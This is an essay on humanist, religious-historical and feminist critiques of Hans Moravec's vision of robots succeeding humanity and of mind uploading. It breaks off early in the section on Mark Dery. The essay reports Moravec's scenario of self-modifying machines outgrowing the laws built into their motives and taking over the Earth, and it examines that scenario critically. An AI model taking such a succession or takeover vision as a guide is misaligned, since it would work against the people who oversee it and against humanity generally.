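# Humanist, Feminist and Cultural Critiques of Disembodied Machine Succession

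## The robot-successor vision the critics answered

Machine succession is the replacement of humanity by intelligent machines as the dominant form of life on Earth. The idea is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a people destroy most of their machines to prevent it. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a small group of scientists and engineers predicted dates for machine succession and welcomed the prospect. Several of them also expected uploading, which means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer, and which writers at the time usually called "downloading". Critics from philosophy, history, cultural criticism and feminist theory answered that this vision was a disguised religion, an expression of hatred for the body, a masculine fantasy, or a misunderstanding of what information is.

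Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the fullest statement of the vision in *Mind Children* (1988), *Robot* (1999), and the articles he wrote between them. He knew from experience how badly robots worked. In *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile for *Wired*, Moravec recalls spending a decade teaching a robot to cross a room. By 1979 the robot reached its goal three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet.

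### From the retina to the robot

Moravec's argument needs a rate of exchange between nerve tissue and computing, and he took it from the retina. Physiologists understood the retina better than any other large piece of the human nervous system, and robot-vision programs already did roughly the same job of picking out spots, lines and motion. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, his own adaptation of *Mind Children*, counted a million fibres in the optic nerve, each delivering about ten results a second, and reckoned that a vision program spends at least 100 instructions on each comparable result:

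$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. He settled on a factor of 10,000, which put a whole brain at ten trillion instructions per second, or 10,000 times the power of the fastest commercial supercomputer of the day. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the century. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

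The factor of 10,000 is a guess. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation" and raised the total to about 100 trillion. A tenfold error would matter little to the argument, because if computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years, it would move the date by less than seven years. The argument would fail, however, if the trend stopped or nobody found the software, and Moravec's record on dates was poor. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled suggesting in a 1978 article that a crash programme might produce humanlike performance in as little as ten years. He also admitted that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 had not arrived. His new estimate was forty years away, the same as in 1988, though for a computer at a tenth of the price.

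Moravec proposed developing robot software by repeating the evolution of animal minds, adding abilities to working robots a few at a time. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) set out four generations of general-purpose robots, one per decade from 2000 to 2040. The first would see, move and handle objects about as well as a reptile, but would not learn as it worked. The second, mammal-like generation would learn from success and failure, and the third, primate-like generation would rehearse actions in an internal simulation of the world before trying them. The fourth would reason like humans, an ability Moravec expected to get largely ready-made from an artificial intelligence industry that would have been perfecting it in the meantime. The machines would then design their own successors.

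### Why he welcomed it

Moravec welcomes all of this, where others might dread it, because of his view of what humanity passes on. People inherit both genes and culture, and culture grows much faster and is increasingly stored outside their bodies, in libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, that culture can survive without human biology. In *Mind Children*, Moravec called this a "genetic takeover" and described a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He meant "progeny" seriously. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that intelligent machines that learn human skills and share human values "can be viewed as children of our minds", and parents want their children to go further than they did.

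When Platt suggested that the machines would bring about humanity's demise, Moravec replied, "I don't consider it a demise", and argued that a new generation of children does not make the previous generation of adults extinct. Another reason was that biological humans would sooner or later face something they could not survive, such as an ice age, a comet or an unstable sun. He was also plainly bored by the prospect of more millennia of "the same old human soap opera". He thought that nobody, including himself and those who opposed the change, had much say in it, since individuals were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder".

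Moravec expected robots to support humans for a time before displacing them. In his 1993 account, governments tax the robot-run companies and pay the proceeds out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Voters control the companies through laws built into the machines' motives, and law-abiding companies suppress any that break the law. When Platt objected that the arrangement looked fundamentally unstable, Moravec agreed, "It is unstable," and said that designing those machines and laws was the most important thing humanity would ever do. He expected that machines that had developed unsupervised in space would eventually want the Earth for themselves, and that their takeover would be "swift and painless".

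Moravec's case depends heavily on comparing the machines to children, and the comparison is weaker than he made it sound. Human children share their parents' nature without anyone planning it, whereas his machines would share only what their builders put in. He allowed in *The Age of Robots* that even the built-in laws would matter less and less once machines far from Earth began to alter themselves. He argued that trustworthiness would still be an advantage among immortals with perfect memories, because cheats would find no partners. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a later New Atlantis essay against the people it labels "extinctionists", objects that love and curiosity are human traits, which nobody can count on in beings that have left humanity behind. Concern for reputation might lead the machines to treat one another decently, but it would give them much less reason to be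 decent to retired humans, who by then would have little to trade.

### The surgery and pattern identity

In *After Life*, Moravec wrote that long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it listening to superior machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. To avoid this, he proposed an operation, and his description of it became the most famous passage in *Mind Children*.

In this scenario, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who is awake, with the skull numbed. The surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain, scans the top few millimetres, and writes a program that imitates them. A computer beside the table runs the program. The patient repeatedly presses and releases a button that lets the program's output override the living tissue, and should notice no difference. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant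 cells, and repeats the process layer by layer until the skull is empty. The abandoned body goes into spasms and dies, and the patient opens new eyes in "a shiny new body" of the style, colour and material they chose.

Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, had already named two rival answers to whether the one who wakes up is the patient. On the body-identity view, a person is the material of a particular human body, so even a perfect copy is somebody new and the original has died. On the pattern-identity view, which Moravec defended, a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body", and the material does not matter. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is mere jelly." His definition includes the body as well as the head, although the surgeon in his story copies only the brain.

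Moravec accepted that if a machine scanned a person, took the original apart and built two copies, both would be that person, at least for the first instant. He compared a person to a message, which remains one message however many books print it and survives as long as one copy does. But copies that go on living grow different from each other, so on his view destroying one immediately loses nobody, while destroying one after a year is murder.

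This is consistent, but it assumes that a person is like a message, which the other side denies. Someone who thinks a person is more like a particular book than like the sentence printed in it can agree with everything Moravec wrote about messages and still refuse the operation. The surgery is more persuasive than the argument because the patient never loses the train of thought, but pattern identity does not require that continuity. Moravec thought that scanning a person once and then building a new copy would be exactly as good, and readers who would consent to the slow operation may well balk at the quick one.

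He openly acknowledged two consequences that critics later held against him. The first was the dualism in his title. He argued that mind arises wholly from matter but has an identity separate from every machine it runs on, because it can move from one to another. The second was that little of the individual might last, since uploaded people would trade memories and skills so freely that separate selves would give way to "larger, communal egos".

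### Two futures, often run together

Uploading turns people into machines, whereas in replacement, machines that were never people take over from them. Either could happen without the other, and an objection to one may not count against the other. If pattern identity is false, the surgeon who performs the upload kills every patient, but robots could still displace everyone who declined the procedure. That displacement could still be a catastrophe even if uploading works perfectly.

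Critics have often treated the two ideas as a single project. In The New Atlantis essay, for instance, humans go extinct through "some combination" of turning themselves into machines and losing an evolutionary competition with machines. Believers also combine the two. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, recounts an AI researcher's memory of a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests that they were the last generation who would need to think about biological procreation, because they could upload their consciousnesses instead. The host was offering a way to go on living as a substitute for having children.

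Moravec gave the critics some excuse for treating uploading and machine succession as one idea. His 1986 essay began by separating them, presenting uploading as his personal answer to "the annoying certainty" that machines would overtake people. By the end, he had concluded that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry the human heritage alone or alongside uploaded people, since competition would mould both into the same thing. That may be true over millions of years, but the difference would matter to anyone alive during the change. In his practical proposals, Moravec himself drew a sharp line between people who converted themselves into robots and those who remained human. In *The Age of Robots*, those who convert give up their legal standing as human beings, their pension, their vote and their right to live on Earth, in return for a severance payment and the freedom of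 space.

### What "disembodied" fits

Critics commonly describe this vision as disembodied, which is partly right because pattern identity makes any particular body dispensable. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, from the early 1990s, Moravec also expected that the robots nearest the Earth, hemmed in by others farther out, would convert themselves into "almost pure computer" as thinking became worth more than physical work.

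The word "disembodied" misdescribes where Moravec thought intelligence comes from. At Stanford he had disagreed with John McCarthy, the founder of its artificial intelligence laboratory, who held that existing computers lacked only the right programs. Moravec's experience with robot vision convinced him otherwise. As he told the story, by the mid-1960s programs were proving theorems and solving calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when researchers gave computers cameras and arms in the early 1970s, the best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Two decades later his own university had built computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but even the best robot for finding and moving the physical pieces would have been complicated and unreliable. He concluded that perceiving and acting are much harder than reasoning, because evolution has been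 refining them for hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand. This was why he wanted to build minds starting with the senses.

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) also asked whether an uploaded person would be a mind without a body and answered, "Not quite." He noted that people floating in a sensory-deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after twelve hours, so an uploaded human would need a steady supply of bodily sensation, from a robot or a simulated body, to stay sane. He allowed $10^{15}$ bits for the brain and a thousand times as much for the body and its surroundings.

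Artificial minds would carry no such burden. Moravec's example of a true mind without a body was an ordinary chess program, which has no representation of wooden pieces or staring opponents. An uploaded human among such minds would resemble a diver in a heavy suit surrounded by dolphins, and would come under economic pressure to drop the simulated body, then the parts of the mind that interpret its sensations, and then the old ways of thinking. What remained might be wonderfully clear-headed, he wrote, but it "could in no sense be considered any longer human". His disagreement with critics who hold that minds need bodies is therefore narrower than it looks. He granted that bodies make minds and that human minds depend on at least the illusion of a body, and denied only that every mind must keep a body permanently.

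### Allies and critics

Other prominent figures shared Moravec's vision. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* that they would, because people would use nanotechnology to engineer replacement bodies and brains for themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took up the same themes in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) credits him with popularizing Moravec's work.

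Some of the early hostility came from other scientists. According to Platt, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in a long review. The humanist and feminist critiques followed in six books. The first five appeared before *Robot*, so they could draw on *Mind Children* and the magazine pieces but not on the final version of Moravec's argument.

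- **1992:** Mary Midgley, a British philosopher, published *Science as Salvation*, on scientific prophecy as a substitute for religion.
- **1996:** Mark Dery, an American cultural critic, published *Escape Velocity*, on cyberculture, the subcultures, art and fiction that had formed around computers and networks.
- **1996:** Claudia Springer, a scholar of film and media, published *Electronic Eros*, on sexual imagery in stories of human fusion with computers.
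- **1996:** Anne Balsamo, a feminist scholar of technology, published *Technologies of the Gendered Body*, on what new technologies do to ideas of male and female bodies.
- **1997:** David Noble, a historian of technology, published *The Religion of Technology*, on the Christian roots of Western engineering ambitions.
- **1999:** N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, published *How We Became Posthuman*, a project that began, according to the book chapter *Self and Skin*, with Moravec's surgery, which struck her as "a nightmare".

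## Machine succession as secularized religion: Midgley and Noble

A secularized religion is a belief without God that keeps the structure of a religious one, such as a fall, an elect, an end of history and eternal life. Moravec's future resembles one because people in it can survive the death of the body, and those who stop being human gain the freedom of space. Mary Midgley and David Noble both thought the resemblance was more than a figure of speech, but explained it differently. Midgley argued that scientists had invented a new myth to meet a need that religion used to meet. Noble argued that Christianity had never gone away, and that Western engineers had been working on a Christian project for a thousand years.

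### Prophecies in the last chapter

Midgley first gave *Science as Salvation* as Gifford Lectures at Edinburgh in 1990. She examined the closing chapters of books by well-known scientists, having noticed that authors who were careful about proteins or particles for most of a book often ended by announcing that humanity, or something it had made, would live for ever and take charge of the universe. Her main cases were biologists and physicists, not roboticists, but several of them expected minds to leave the body and run as programs on other material, which is Moravec's pattern identity on a cosmic scale.

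*Evolution as a Religion* (Midgley, 1987), an article condensed from her earlier book of that name, examines the last chapter of a book on the chemical origins of life by William Day, a molecular biologist. Day held that evolution is essentially the growth of intelligence. He concluded that humanity would split into types with different mental faculties, and that these would give rise to "Omega man", a separate species with powers that people could imagine only as supernatural. Because the great steps in evolution had been coming at shorter and shorter intervals, Day thought the next might be due in under 10,000 years. Ordinary evolution could not work that fast, so he concluded that "Man will make him."

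Midgley first compares Day's prophecy of Omega man with evolutionary theory. Lamarck and Herbert Spencer pictured evolution as an escalator rising from lifeless matter through animals to humanity and beyond. Darwin distrusted this picture, and natural selection does not need it. Species branch, some stay the same or regress, and nothing in the theory makes intelligence the goal of evolution. The only other support Midgley finds for the prediction is a weak argument about intervals and a sentence that begins "If evolution is to proceed". She concludes that Day believed in Omega man because he wanted the upward progress to continue.

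In *Evolution as a Religion: Mary Midgley's Hopes and Fears*, O'Hear (2020) objects to Midgley's attempt to clear Darwin himself of this kind of thinking. He has a point, since Darwin predicts in the last chapter of *On the Origin of Species* that bodily and mental endowments "will tend to progress towards perfection". But Midgley's case against Day needs only Darwin's theory, which doesn't guarantee such progress, whatever Darwin hoped.

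Midgley then asks what Omega man would be like. Anyone who wants a better human has to say better at what, and she considers supereinstein, superbuddha and supernapoleon before suggesting a compromise designed by a committee. Day's answer is more intelligence, which in Midgley's view is useful but makes bad people more dangerous. She also doubts that a lesser being can design a greater one, suggesting that fools could not invent a genius and dishonest people could not invent an honest one. The first example is weaker, because programmers have written chess programs that beat them easily, so people can build things that surpass them in a skill. It is harder to know whether they can build something with better aims than their own, and Moravec does not settle that by calling the machines "children".

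Midgley's other examples were more prominent than Day. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal predicted that an aristocracy of scientists would take over government, eventually become a new species and "leave humanity behind". Midgley saw this as a clue to why Day expected Omega man to be reproductively isolated, which nothing in Day's biology explained. Between the wars, H. G. Wells and others had popularized the idea that scientists should form a separate caste and run the world. *Pork Pie in the Sky*, a journal editorial on *Science as Salvation*, highlights another passage she quotes from Bernal, in which humanity colonizes space and turns the stars into "efficient heat-engines". In a later foreword to his 1929 book (Bernal, 1970), Bernal wrote that the essay still seemed to him to have "validity in its own right".

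In *The Idea of Salvation Through Science*, an article from the same year as her book, Midgley discusses John Barrow and Frank Tipler, two physicists who end *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* with what they call the Omega Point. They claim that at that final moment life will control all matter in every logically possible universe and will have stored all the information that is logically possible to know. They add in a footnote that a theologian might wish to call life at that stage omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient. Humanity's descendants will reach this point by becoming computer programs and filling all of space. Midgley asks why anyone should want to store so much information. Storage is for use, as Aristotle pointed out, so it cannot be the aim of everything. She thinks the real aim is to avoid dying.

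Midgley reads the physicist Freeman Dyson in the same way. In a 1979 paper, Dyson argued that life could go on forever in a cooling universe. Midgley describes his proposal as programs running on something like cosmic dust, living very slowly and hibernating to save energy. She jokes that they would wake now and then to do mathematics and talk quietly about it. Her point is that Dyson has removed everything from life except information processing, leaving something few people would choose except as an alternative to death.

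Dyson also proposed adapting human beings for outdoor life on Mars, which Midgley compared to engineering flying pigs. A mammal's skeleton rules out flying pigs, so a biologist who wanted to engineer one would first have to explain how to get round the skeleton. Enthusiasts usually answered such doubts by saying that people once thought no train could travel faster than twenty miles an hour. Midgley replied that George and Robert Stephenson, who built the early locomotives, tested their work at every step, and their backers could see what they were doing. Faith of that kind is part of science, because the people who hold it can give reasons. Moravec meets this standard better than Day, since he built and tested robots for years and published a calculation that anyone could check, but he had no working version of the brain surgery he described.

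Some scientists told Midgley that everybody knows not to take first and last chapters seriously. She did not accept this defense: "Putting these prophecies in a special part of the book will not disinfect them." Plato put myths at the end of his arguments, she noted, but he labelled them as myths. She argued that an author who pleads science fiction must openly withdraw the claim to scientific standing. The theologian Gustafson (1993), in an admiring review, *Scientific Dreamers and Religious Speculation*, thought she had been unfair to Dyson on this point. In *Infinite in All Directions*, Dyson warns readers that he is giving up "any pretext of being scientifically respectable" and mixing science with science fiction, which is very nearly the withdrawal she demanded. However, that warning does not cover his 1979 paper in *Reviews of Modern Physics*.

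### Why myths need moral judgment

Midgley thought that advising scientists to stick to facts had caused the trouble. *Science as Salvation* (Midgley, 1992) describes myth-making as "a vital human function" and not only a private vice. By a myth she means a story whose symbolic power does not depend on whether it is true. Her later book *The Myths We Live By* describes myths as networks of symbols that suggest ways of interpreting the world.

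Midgley argues from ordinary knowledge that nobody can do without myths, or world-pictures. To say "this is carbon", a person has to know some chemistry, and chemistry makes sense only inside a wider picture of the world. Bertrand Russell tried to build knowledge out of separate particular facts, but Midgley says he still had a myth and was not critical of it. People who believe they have removed every world-picture from science still have one, but no longer examine it.

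In Midgley's account, seventeenth-century scientists studied nature to celebrate the God who had made it, so they naturally connected science with salvation. Later generations pushed God into the background but kept the ways of thinking that had centred on him. In the twentieth century, Karl Popper and his followers narrowed science further, to particular facts established by standard methods. That left no respectable place for the hopes people still had for science, so writers put them in their last chapters, where nobody checked them. Midgley compares the pattern to anorexia followed by bulimia. Her explanation is a psychological guess supported mainly by the texts, but it does explain why extravagant prophecies appear at the end of otherwise austere books.

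Midgley calls the result a religion, knowing that the word is elastic. A religion need not have a God, since Taoism and early Buddhism do without one, and early Judaism seems to have done without life after death. She gives more weight to faith, which she describes as the sense of having a place in an ordered whole whose aims are larger than one's own and can justify sacrifice. Marxism and the belief in evolution as endless ascent also have systems of thought that explain why everybody ought to put them first, which a personal devotion to golf does not. They have prophets, heretics and a promised future, and their believers try to convert people.

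If people must have myths, and a myth can be powerful without being true, then calling something a myth does not refute it, and a critic has to ask how it affects the people who live by it. Midgley, in a verdict Gustafson quotes at length, says that the contempt for earthly life in the myth of machine succession is "not just meaningless; it is disastrous". In this myth, the living world is waste matter and the body is "a rather unsatisfactory ship in which the intellect has to sail". The intellect it glorifies is narrow, occupied with collecting facts and leaving no place for feeling.

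The myth also has very little to offer most people. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a geneticist who held a gentler version of the same faith, worried that the multitudes might be superfluous if a few geniuses made all the progress. He decided that humanity needed many climbers so that somebody would reach the summit. In *Evolution as a Religion*, Midgley asks in what spirit anyone could write that as the epitaph for nearly the whole human race. She credits Dobzhansky with noticing the problem, which Day and the biologist Francis Crick did not consider. In their versions, the scientists design the superhuman in their own improved image while everyone else watches.

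Midgley's last complaint is that the project does nothing about famine, the arms race or the destruction of the biosphere. Even if it worked, it would take too long, and it might tempt people to put off those problems in the hope that superior beings will solve them. Peace and brotherhood are also distant aims, but people can begin to practise them now. Midgley did not believe in God or an afterlife, so she thought salvation could not wait for a planned future state.

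Midgley's logical objection is that the prophets treat predictions, which rest on evidence, and ideals, which rest on values, as interchangeable. She says they present a future as obligatory because it is going to happen anyway, and as inevitable because it is good. Of the charges against Moravec, this one fits him most closely, since he said that nobody could do much to stop the machines and argued that people should be glad of them. He also advised people how to build the machines, one generation of robots at a time, which weakens the possible reply that he was only advising them how to feel about something they could not prevent.

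Midgley names two "groundless superstitions" that readers mistake for science. The first is predestined progress, against which she makes a strong case. The second is the belief that people are really the same as computer programs. She contrasts this belief with Thomas Aquinas's view, taken from Aristotle, that soul and body are continuous. In the article she gives little support for Aquinas's view, and Moravec could have accepted much of what she says, since he also held that minds arise from matter. They disagree about whether a mind can move from one kind of matter to another.

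### From Adam to the engineers

Noble had spent twenty years writing about technology and power. *America by Design* (1977) examined the role of corporations, and *Forces of Production* (1984) argued that the US Air Force and factory managers had shaped automated machine tools to suit themselves. In *The Religion of Technology* he turned to the beliefs of the people who made technology.

Noble expected readers to take the title of *The Religion of Technology* as a metaphor, and he told them to take it literally. *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, an essay on the technology blog The Frailest Thing, quotes the passage in which he explains that technology and religion developed together "literally and historically", and that technological work "has been and remains suffused with religious belief". He distinguished this from the claims that technology resembles religion or has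 become a new secular religion with its own clergy and rituals. On this account, calling machine succession a secularized religion understates how religious it still is.

Christians once saw the crafts as a distraction from spiritual things or, at best, a comfort for fallen humanity. Noble traces the change in this attitude to John Scotus Erigena, a ninth-century philosopher at the court of Charlemagne's grandson Charles the Bald. In Erigena's view, God had made Adam in his own image and given him complete knowledge and dominion over nature. The Fall had obscured that knowledge, but people could recover part of it, and part of their likeness to God, by studying and practising the mechanical arts. The arts therefore became "man's links with the Divine", a phrase of Noble's that Stalder quotes in his review of *The Religion of Technology*. According to Scialabba's *Visionaries fulfilling the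 divine plan*, Noble places the main effects of this change in the Benedictine monasteries, which had windmills, watermills, clocks and metal forges.

In the twelfth century, Hugh of St Victor in Paris took up the idea that the crafts restore humanity's likeness to God. Joachim of Fiore, an abbot in Calabria, expected the end of the world to approach through a final age in which knowledge would increase. This was a form of millenarianism, the belief in a coming age of perfection on earth, which many Christians imagined as a thousand-year rule of the saints. A century later, the Franciscan Roger Bacon combined the two ideas, so that recovering what Adam had lost became a task to complete before the world ended. He believed the useful arts would restore humanity's likeness to God and help it withstand Antichrist.

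Francis Bacon passed the project on to modern science. He wanted knowledge to relieve human misery and to win back Adam's dominion over nature, and his *New Atlantis* imagines scientists curing incurable diseases and making new species. His English followers saw each conquest of nature as a step towards the millennium. According to Noble, the Freemasons then carried the religion of technology into a less religious age, through engineering and schools such as the École Polytechnique in Paris. Auguste Comte, the founder of positivism, expected science to regenerate mankind, and Noble thought Comte had reproduced the medieval outlook almost whole. In the United States the same hopes mixed with Protestant revivals and with the belief that America was a new Eden.

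The second half of Noble's *The Religion of Technology* covers four "technologies of transcendence": atomic weapons, space exploration, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. The space chapter has the plainest evidence. The crew of Apollo 8 read from Genesis while orbiting the Moon, and Edwin Aldrin took communion after landing there.

### "The Immortal Mind"

Noble's chapter on artificial intelligence starts with Descartes, who saw thought as the heavenly part of a person and the body as an obstacle to it. According to *The Religion of Technology*, a detailed magazine review (Trotter, 1998), Noble then asks how the immortal mind might be freed from its bodily prison. Descartes's successors tried to write down the rules of thought so exactly that something other than a person could follow them. George Boole, a devout nineteenth-century mathematician, turned logic into a two-valued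 algebra that later became the logic of digital computers. He believed that studying the workings of the mind brought one closer to God.

Alan Turing, the next figure in the line, is a weaker example. *Of God and the Machine*, a favourable review in the Los Angeles Times, quotes him as affirming that the builders of intelligent machines are instruments of God's will, "providing mansions for the souls He creates". Turing wrote those words in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in answer to the objection that only God can give a thing a soul. He had just told his readers that he accepted no part of the objection but would reply in theological terms. He was a sceptic being polite to believers, or perhaps teasing them, so the quotation is poor evidence that he saw himself as God's instrument.

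After the Second World War, military agencies paid for much of the research on artificial intelligence, including Marvin Minsky's. Noble traces how the field's first aim, to imitate human thinking, grew into the hope of a new artificial species that would replace humans. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, ranked artificial intelligence with the creation of the world and the appearance of life as one of the three great events in the history of the universe. The writer Rudy Rucker said that humanity's destiny was "to pass the torch of life and intelligence" to the computer.

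Hopes for machine succession ran alongside hopes for personal survival. Daniel Crevier, a historian of the field, argued that belief in life after death is compatible with the view that minds emerge from physical processes, because a machine could support the mind once the body had gone. Noble commented, "Christ was resurrected in a new body; why not a machine?" Moravec combined the two hopes. He noted that with enough copies in different places "our permanent death would be unlikely", and he imagined a civilization spreading out from the Sun until it had turned the whole universe into one thinking thing. The Frailest Thing describes this combination as Frankenstein meeting Faust. Moravec's critics often treat replacement and uploading as one idea, and Noble's account suggests that they do so because the Christian God both creates life and saves it from death.

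The chapter fits Moravec better than it fits Turing. Moravec had acknowledged his own dualism, so a historian can fairly connect him with Descartes. The connection between Descartes and the monks is weaker. Adam had a body and lived in a garden, and the perfection that Erigena hoped to recover included dominion over the earth, whereas Moravec wanted to leave both the body and the earth. Christian teaching also promises the resurrection of the body, which is one reason The Frailest Thing calls the religion of technology a Christian heresy. The religion of technology also drops divine grace and the moral side of human brokenness, and seems to have no last judgment. A heresy does descend from the faith it departs from, but this one omits so much that "literally" is a strong word for what remains.

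Some of the chapter's best stories are not Christian. Stalder repeats Noble's amused report that Minsky, John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener all believed they were descended from the rabbi of Prague who, in Jewish legend, brought a clay figure called the Golem to life. The legend is about making an artificial being, but it has nothing to do with the millennium of Joachim and the Franciscans.

Noble ends by arguing that modern technologies have failed to meet basic human needs because "they have never really been about meeting them". Their makers wanted to rise above such needs and, absorbed in "essentially religious reveries", paid little attention to what governments and companies did with their work. The promise of restored perfection was also never for everyone. Monks, Masons and engineers formed a succession of closed brotherhoods in the service of power, and Noble adds in an appendix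 that their members were men. He concludes that "the technological pursuit of salvation has become a threat to our survival". He wants to turn technical ability towards "more worldly and humane ends", but Trotter complains that he hardly says how.

The conclusion that religion is the menace holds only if religion historically helped shape choices about technology. The Book of Revelation is not needed to explain why an air force buys weapons and not food, and in his earlier books Noble himself had explained such choices by asking who paid for them.

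### Motive or excuse?

Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, doubted that religion had driven technological development. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Noble's "The Religion of Technology"*, he proposed that people wanted better tools anyway and that religion supplied a "post factum justification". In a Christian society, anyone who promoted a new technique had to show that it was godly, or risk suspicion of worldliness or even magic. As evidence, Barnes noted that the horse collar, the spread of windmills and new methods of glass-making all came before Joachim, whom he took as Noble's first major example.

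The dates are less of a problem for Noble than Barnes thought, because Noble's account starts with Erigena, some three centuries before Joachim. But the earlier start does not establish Noble's causal claim. In Scialabba's summary, the reason for the new attitude is uncertain, and one possibility is that the horse collar and the iron plough had already transformed daily life north of the Alps, in which case the tools changed the theology.

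The monks' conduct is better evidence than their philosophers' writings, and it also counts against Noble. He built on the historians Lynn White, who argued in the 1960s that Christianity shaped Europe's relationship to technology, and George Ovitt, who tested that argument on medieval attitudes to labour. According to The Frailest Thing's *Christianity and the History of Technology* (2012), Ovitt found good reason to qualify White's claims significantly. The Frailest Thing's *Innovation, Technology, and the Church (Part One)* reports his finding that the Benedictines gave up manual labour once they could get lay brothers or paid workers to do it. Monks who believed that craft work restored the image of God in them would have been slower to hand it over.

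A weaker version of Noble's thesis survives this. Religious approval can make invention respectable without producing any particular invention, and over several centuries that respectability may matter a good deal. The Los Angeles Times review defends Noble along these lines. Europe lagged behind China in technology around the year 1000 but led in the most important fields by the late sixteenth century, and the reviewer thinks the new dignity of the useful arts is part of the reason. White had written in *Cultural Climates and Technological Advance in the Middle Ages* that historical explanation is seldom a matter of "one billiard ball striking another". Historians gather other facts that shed light on the one they want to understand. Noble's theologians may help explain Europe's technological rise in this way, even if they did not directly cause it.

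The historian Keith Thomas, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1998, accepted that religion had encouraged science in the age of Boyle and Newton, but not that it explained technology in general. He argued that Christian millenarianism cannot account for Japanese inventiveness or the Soviet space programme. He doubted that even in the seventeenth century Bacon's Puritan followers achieved much more in practice than French and Dutch scientists who expected no millennium. These cases show that technology can flourish without millenarian belief, but they leave open how much that belief contributed where it was present.

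The twentieth-century chapters worried both reviewers more. Barnes wanted to know what proportion of engineers, biologists and funders connected their work with religion, and Noble gives no figures. Noble also concedes that most researchers in artificial intelligence and artificial life were "professed agnostics or atheists". Thomas accused him of mistaking metaphors for beliefs. Noble had taken a Human Genome Project founder's phrase "vision of the grail" as a sign of medieval Christianity's lasting influence. Thomas replied that, by the same reasoning, rockets and missions named Mercury, Saturn and Apollo would prove the importance of the ancient gods.

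Thomas's most damaging criticism is that Noble uses "religion" to mean at least five things, including the hope of undoing the Fall, preparation for the return of Christ, the use of powers that people once reserved for God, and even the ordinary wish to make life easier. With so many meanings, almost any ambitious project will confirm Noble's thesis. This badly weakens the chapter on artificial intelligence, where Noble can place Boole and Moravec in one tradition only by using the word in two senses. Boole wanted to understand God by studying the mind, whereas Moravec wanted powers that earlier ages thought only God possessed.

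Yet Barnes's explanation does not work for Moravec either. If religion served as an excuse, people should have stopped using it when they no longer needed one, and Barnes himself concludes that in less religious times nobody will justify technology on religious-sounding grounds. Roboticists in the 1980s were unlikely to be accused of worldliness, but Moravec and others still wrote about eternal life, and Noble found a description of cyberspace as the New Jerusalem of the Book of Revelation. This language was more likely to embarrass their colleagues than to reassure them.

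These writers may have inherited the hope from Christianity, as Noble thought, or they may have arrived at it independently because engineers also fear death. Midgley's account needs only the second explanation, so it can be right even if Noble's history is wrong. To establish the first, Noble would have to show how the belief reached people who did not go to church. The closest evidence comes from Stefan Helmreich, an anthropologist whom The Frailest Thing quotes. He studied artificial-life researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico and found that biblical stories of creation "haunted" their discussions of why a computer might count as a world. Unlike a list of quotations, fieldwork of this kind can trace an idea through a particular group of people. Robert Geraci later made a closer comparison between the robotics books and apocalyptic writing. Whether a religious origin would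 make the forecast less likely to come true is a separate question.

### Gnostics and cyberspace

Two books at the end of the decade extended the argument from engineers to the users of computer networks. In *TechGnosis* (1998), Erik Davis, an American writer on religion and popular culture, argued that new communications media have repeatedly attracted magical and mystical hopes. He compared the wish to escape into information with Gnosticism, a group of ancient beliefs in which a divine spark is trapped in matter and freed through secret knowledge. This comparison fits Moravec better than Noble's Adam does, since the Gnostics did want to leave the body. In *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace* (1999), the Australian science writer Margaret Wertheim traced how medieval Christians' belief in separate places for soul and body gave way to a modern physics with room only for the body. She argued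 that cyberspace drew religious hopes because it seemed to offer the mind somewhere to go again. She objected on moral grounds that people who hoped to enter this digital heaven did not have to change how they lived, as Christians had been expected to do.

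## Hatred of the body and escape from politics: Dery

Mark Dery wrote about the users of computer networks before Davis and Wertheim did, and his question was more political. He wanted to know what people stopped noticing while they hoped for transcendence, whereas Noble wanted to know where engineers got such hopes.

*Escape Velocity* (1996) is mostly reporting. Dery covers "cyber-hippies" who took smart drugs and looked to virtual reality for the altered states that LSD had offered in the 1960s, and "technopagans" who used personal computers in magical rituals. He also covers rock musicians who processed their voices until they sounded synthetic, and people who looked for sex on electronic bulletin boards. He writes at length about Mark Pauline, whose group Survival Research Laboratories staged battles between machines made from scrap. The last and longest chapter moves from prosthetics,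 plastic surgery and the *Terminator* films to people who hoped to leave the human body altogether. In the introduction, Dery calls the book "less about technology than it is about the stories we tell ourselves about technology" (quoted in Hollinger, 1997, *The Technobody and its Discontents*).

Dery liked much of what he saw. In an e-mail interview with Lovink (1996), *Building a Progressive, Pragmatic Futurism*, he said he found the destruction at Pauline's shows exhilarating, and he mocked the idea that such pleasures need redeeming qualities.

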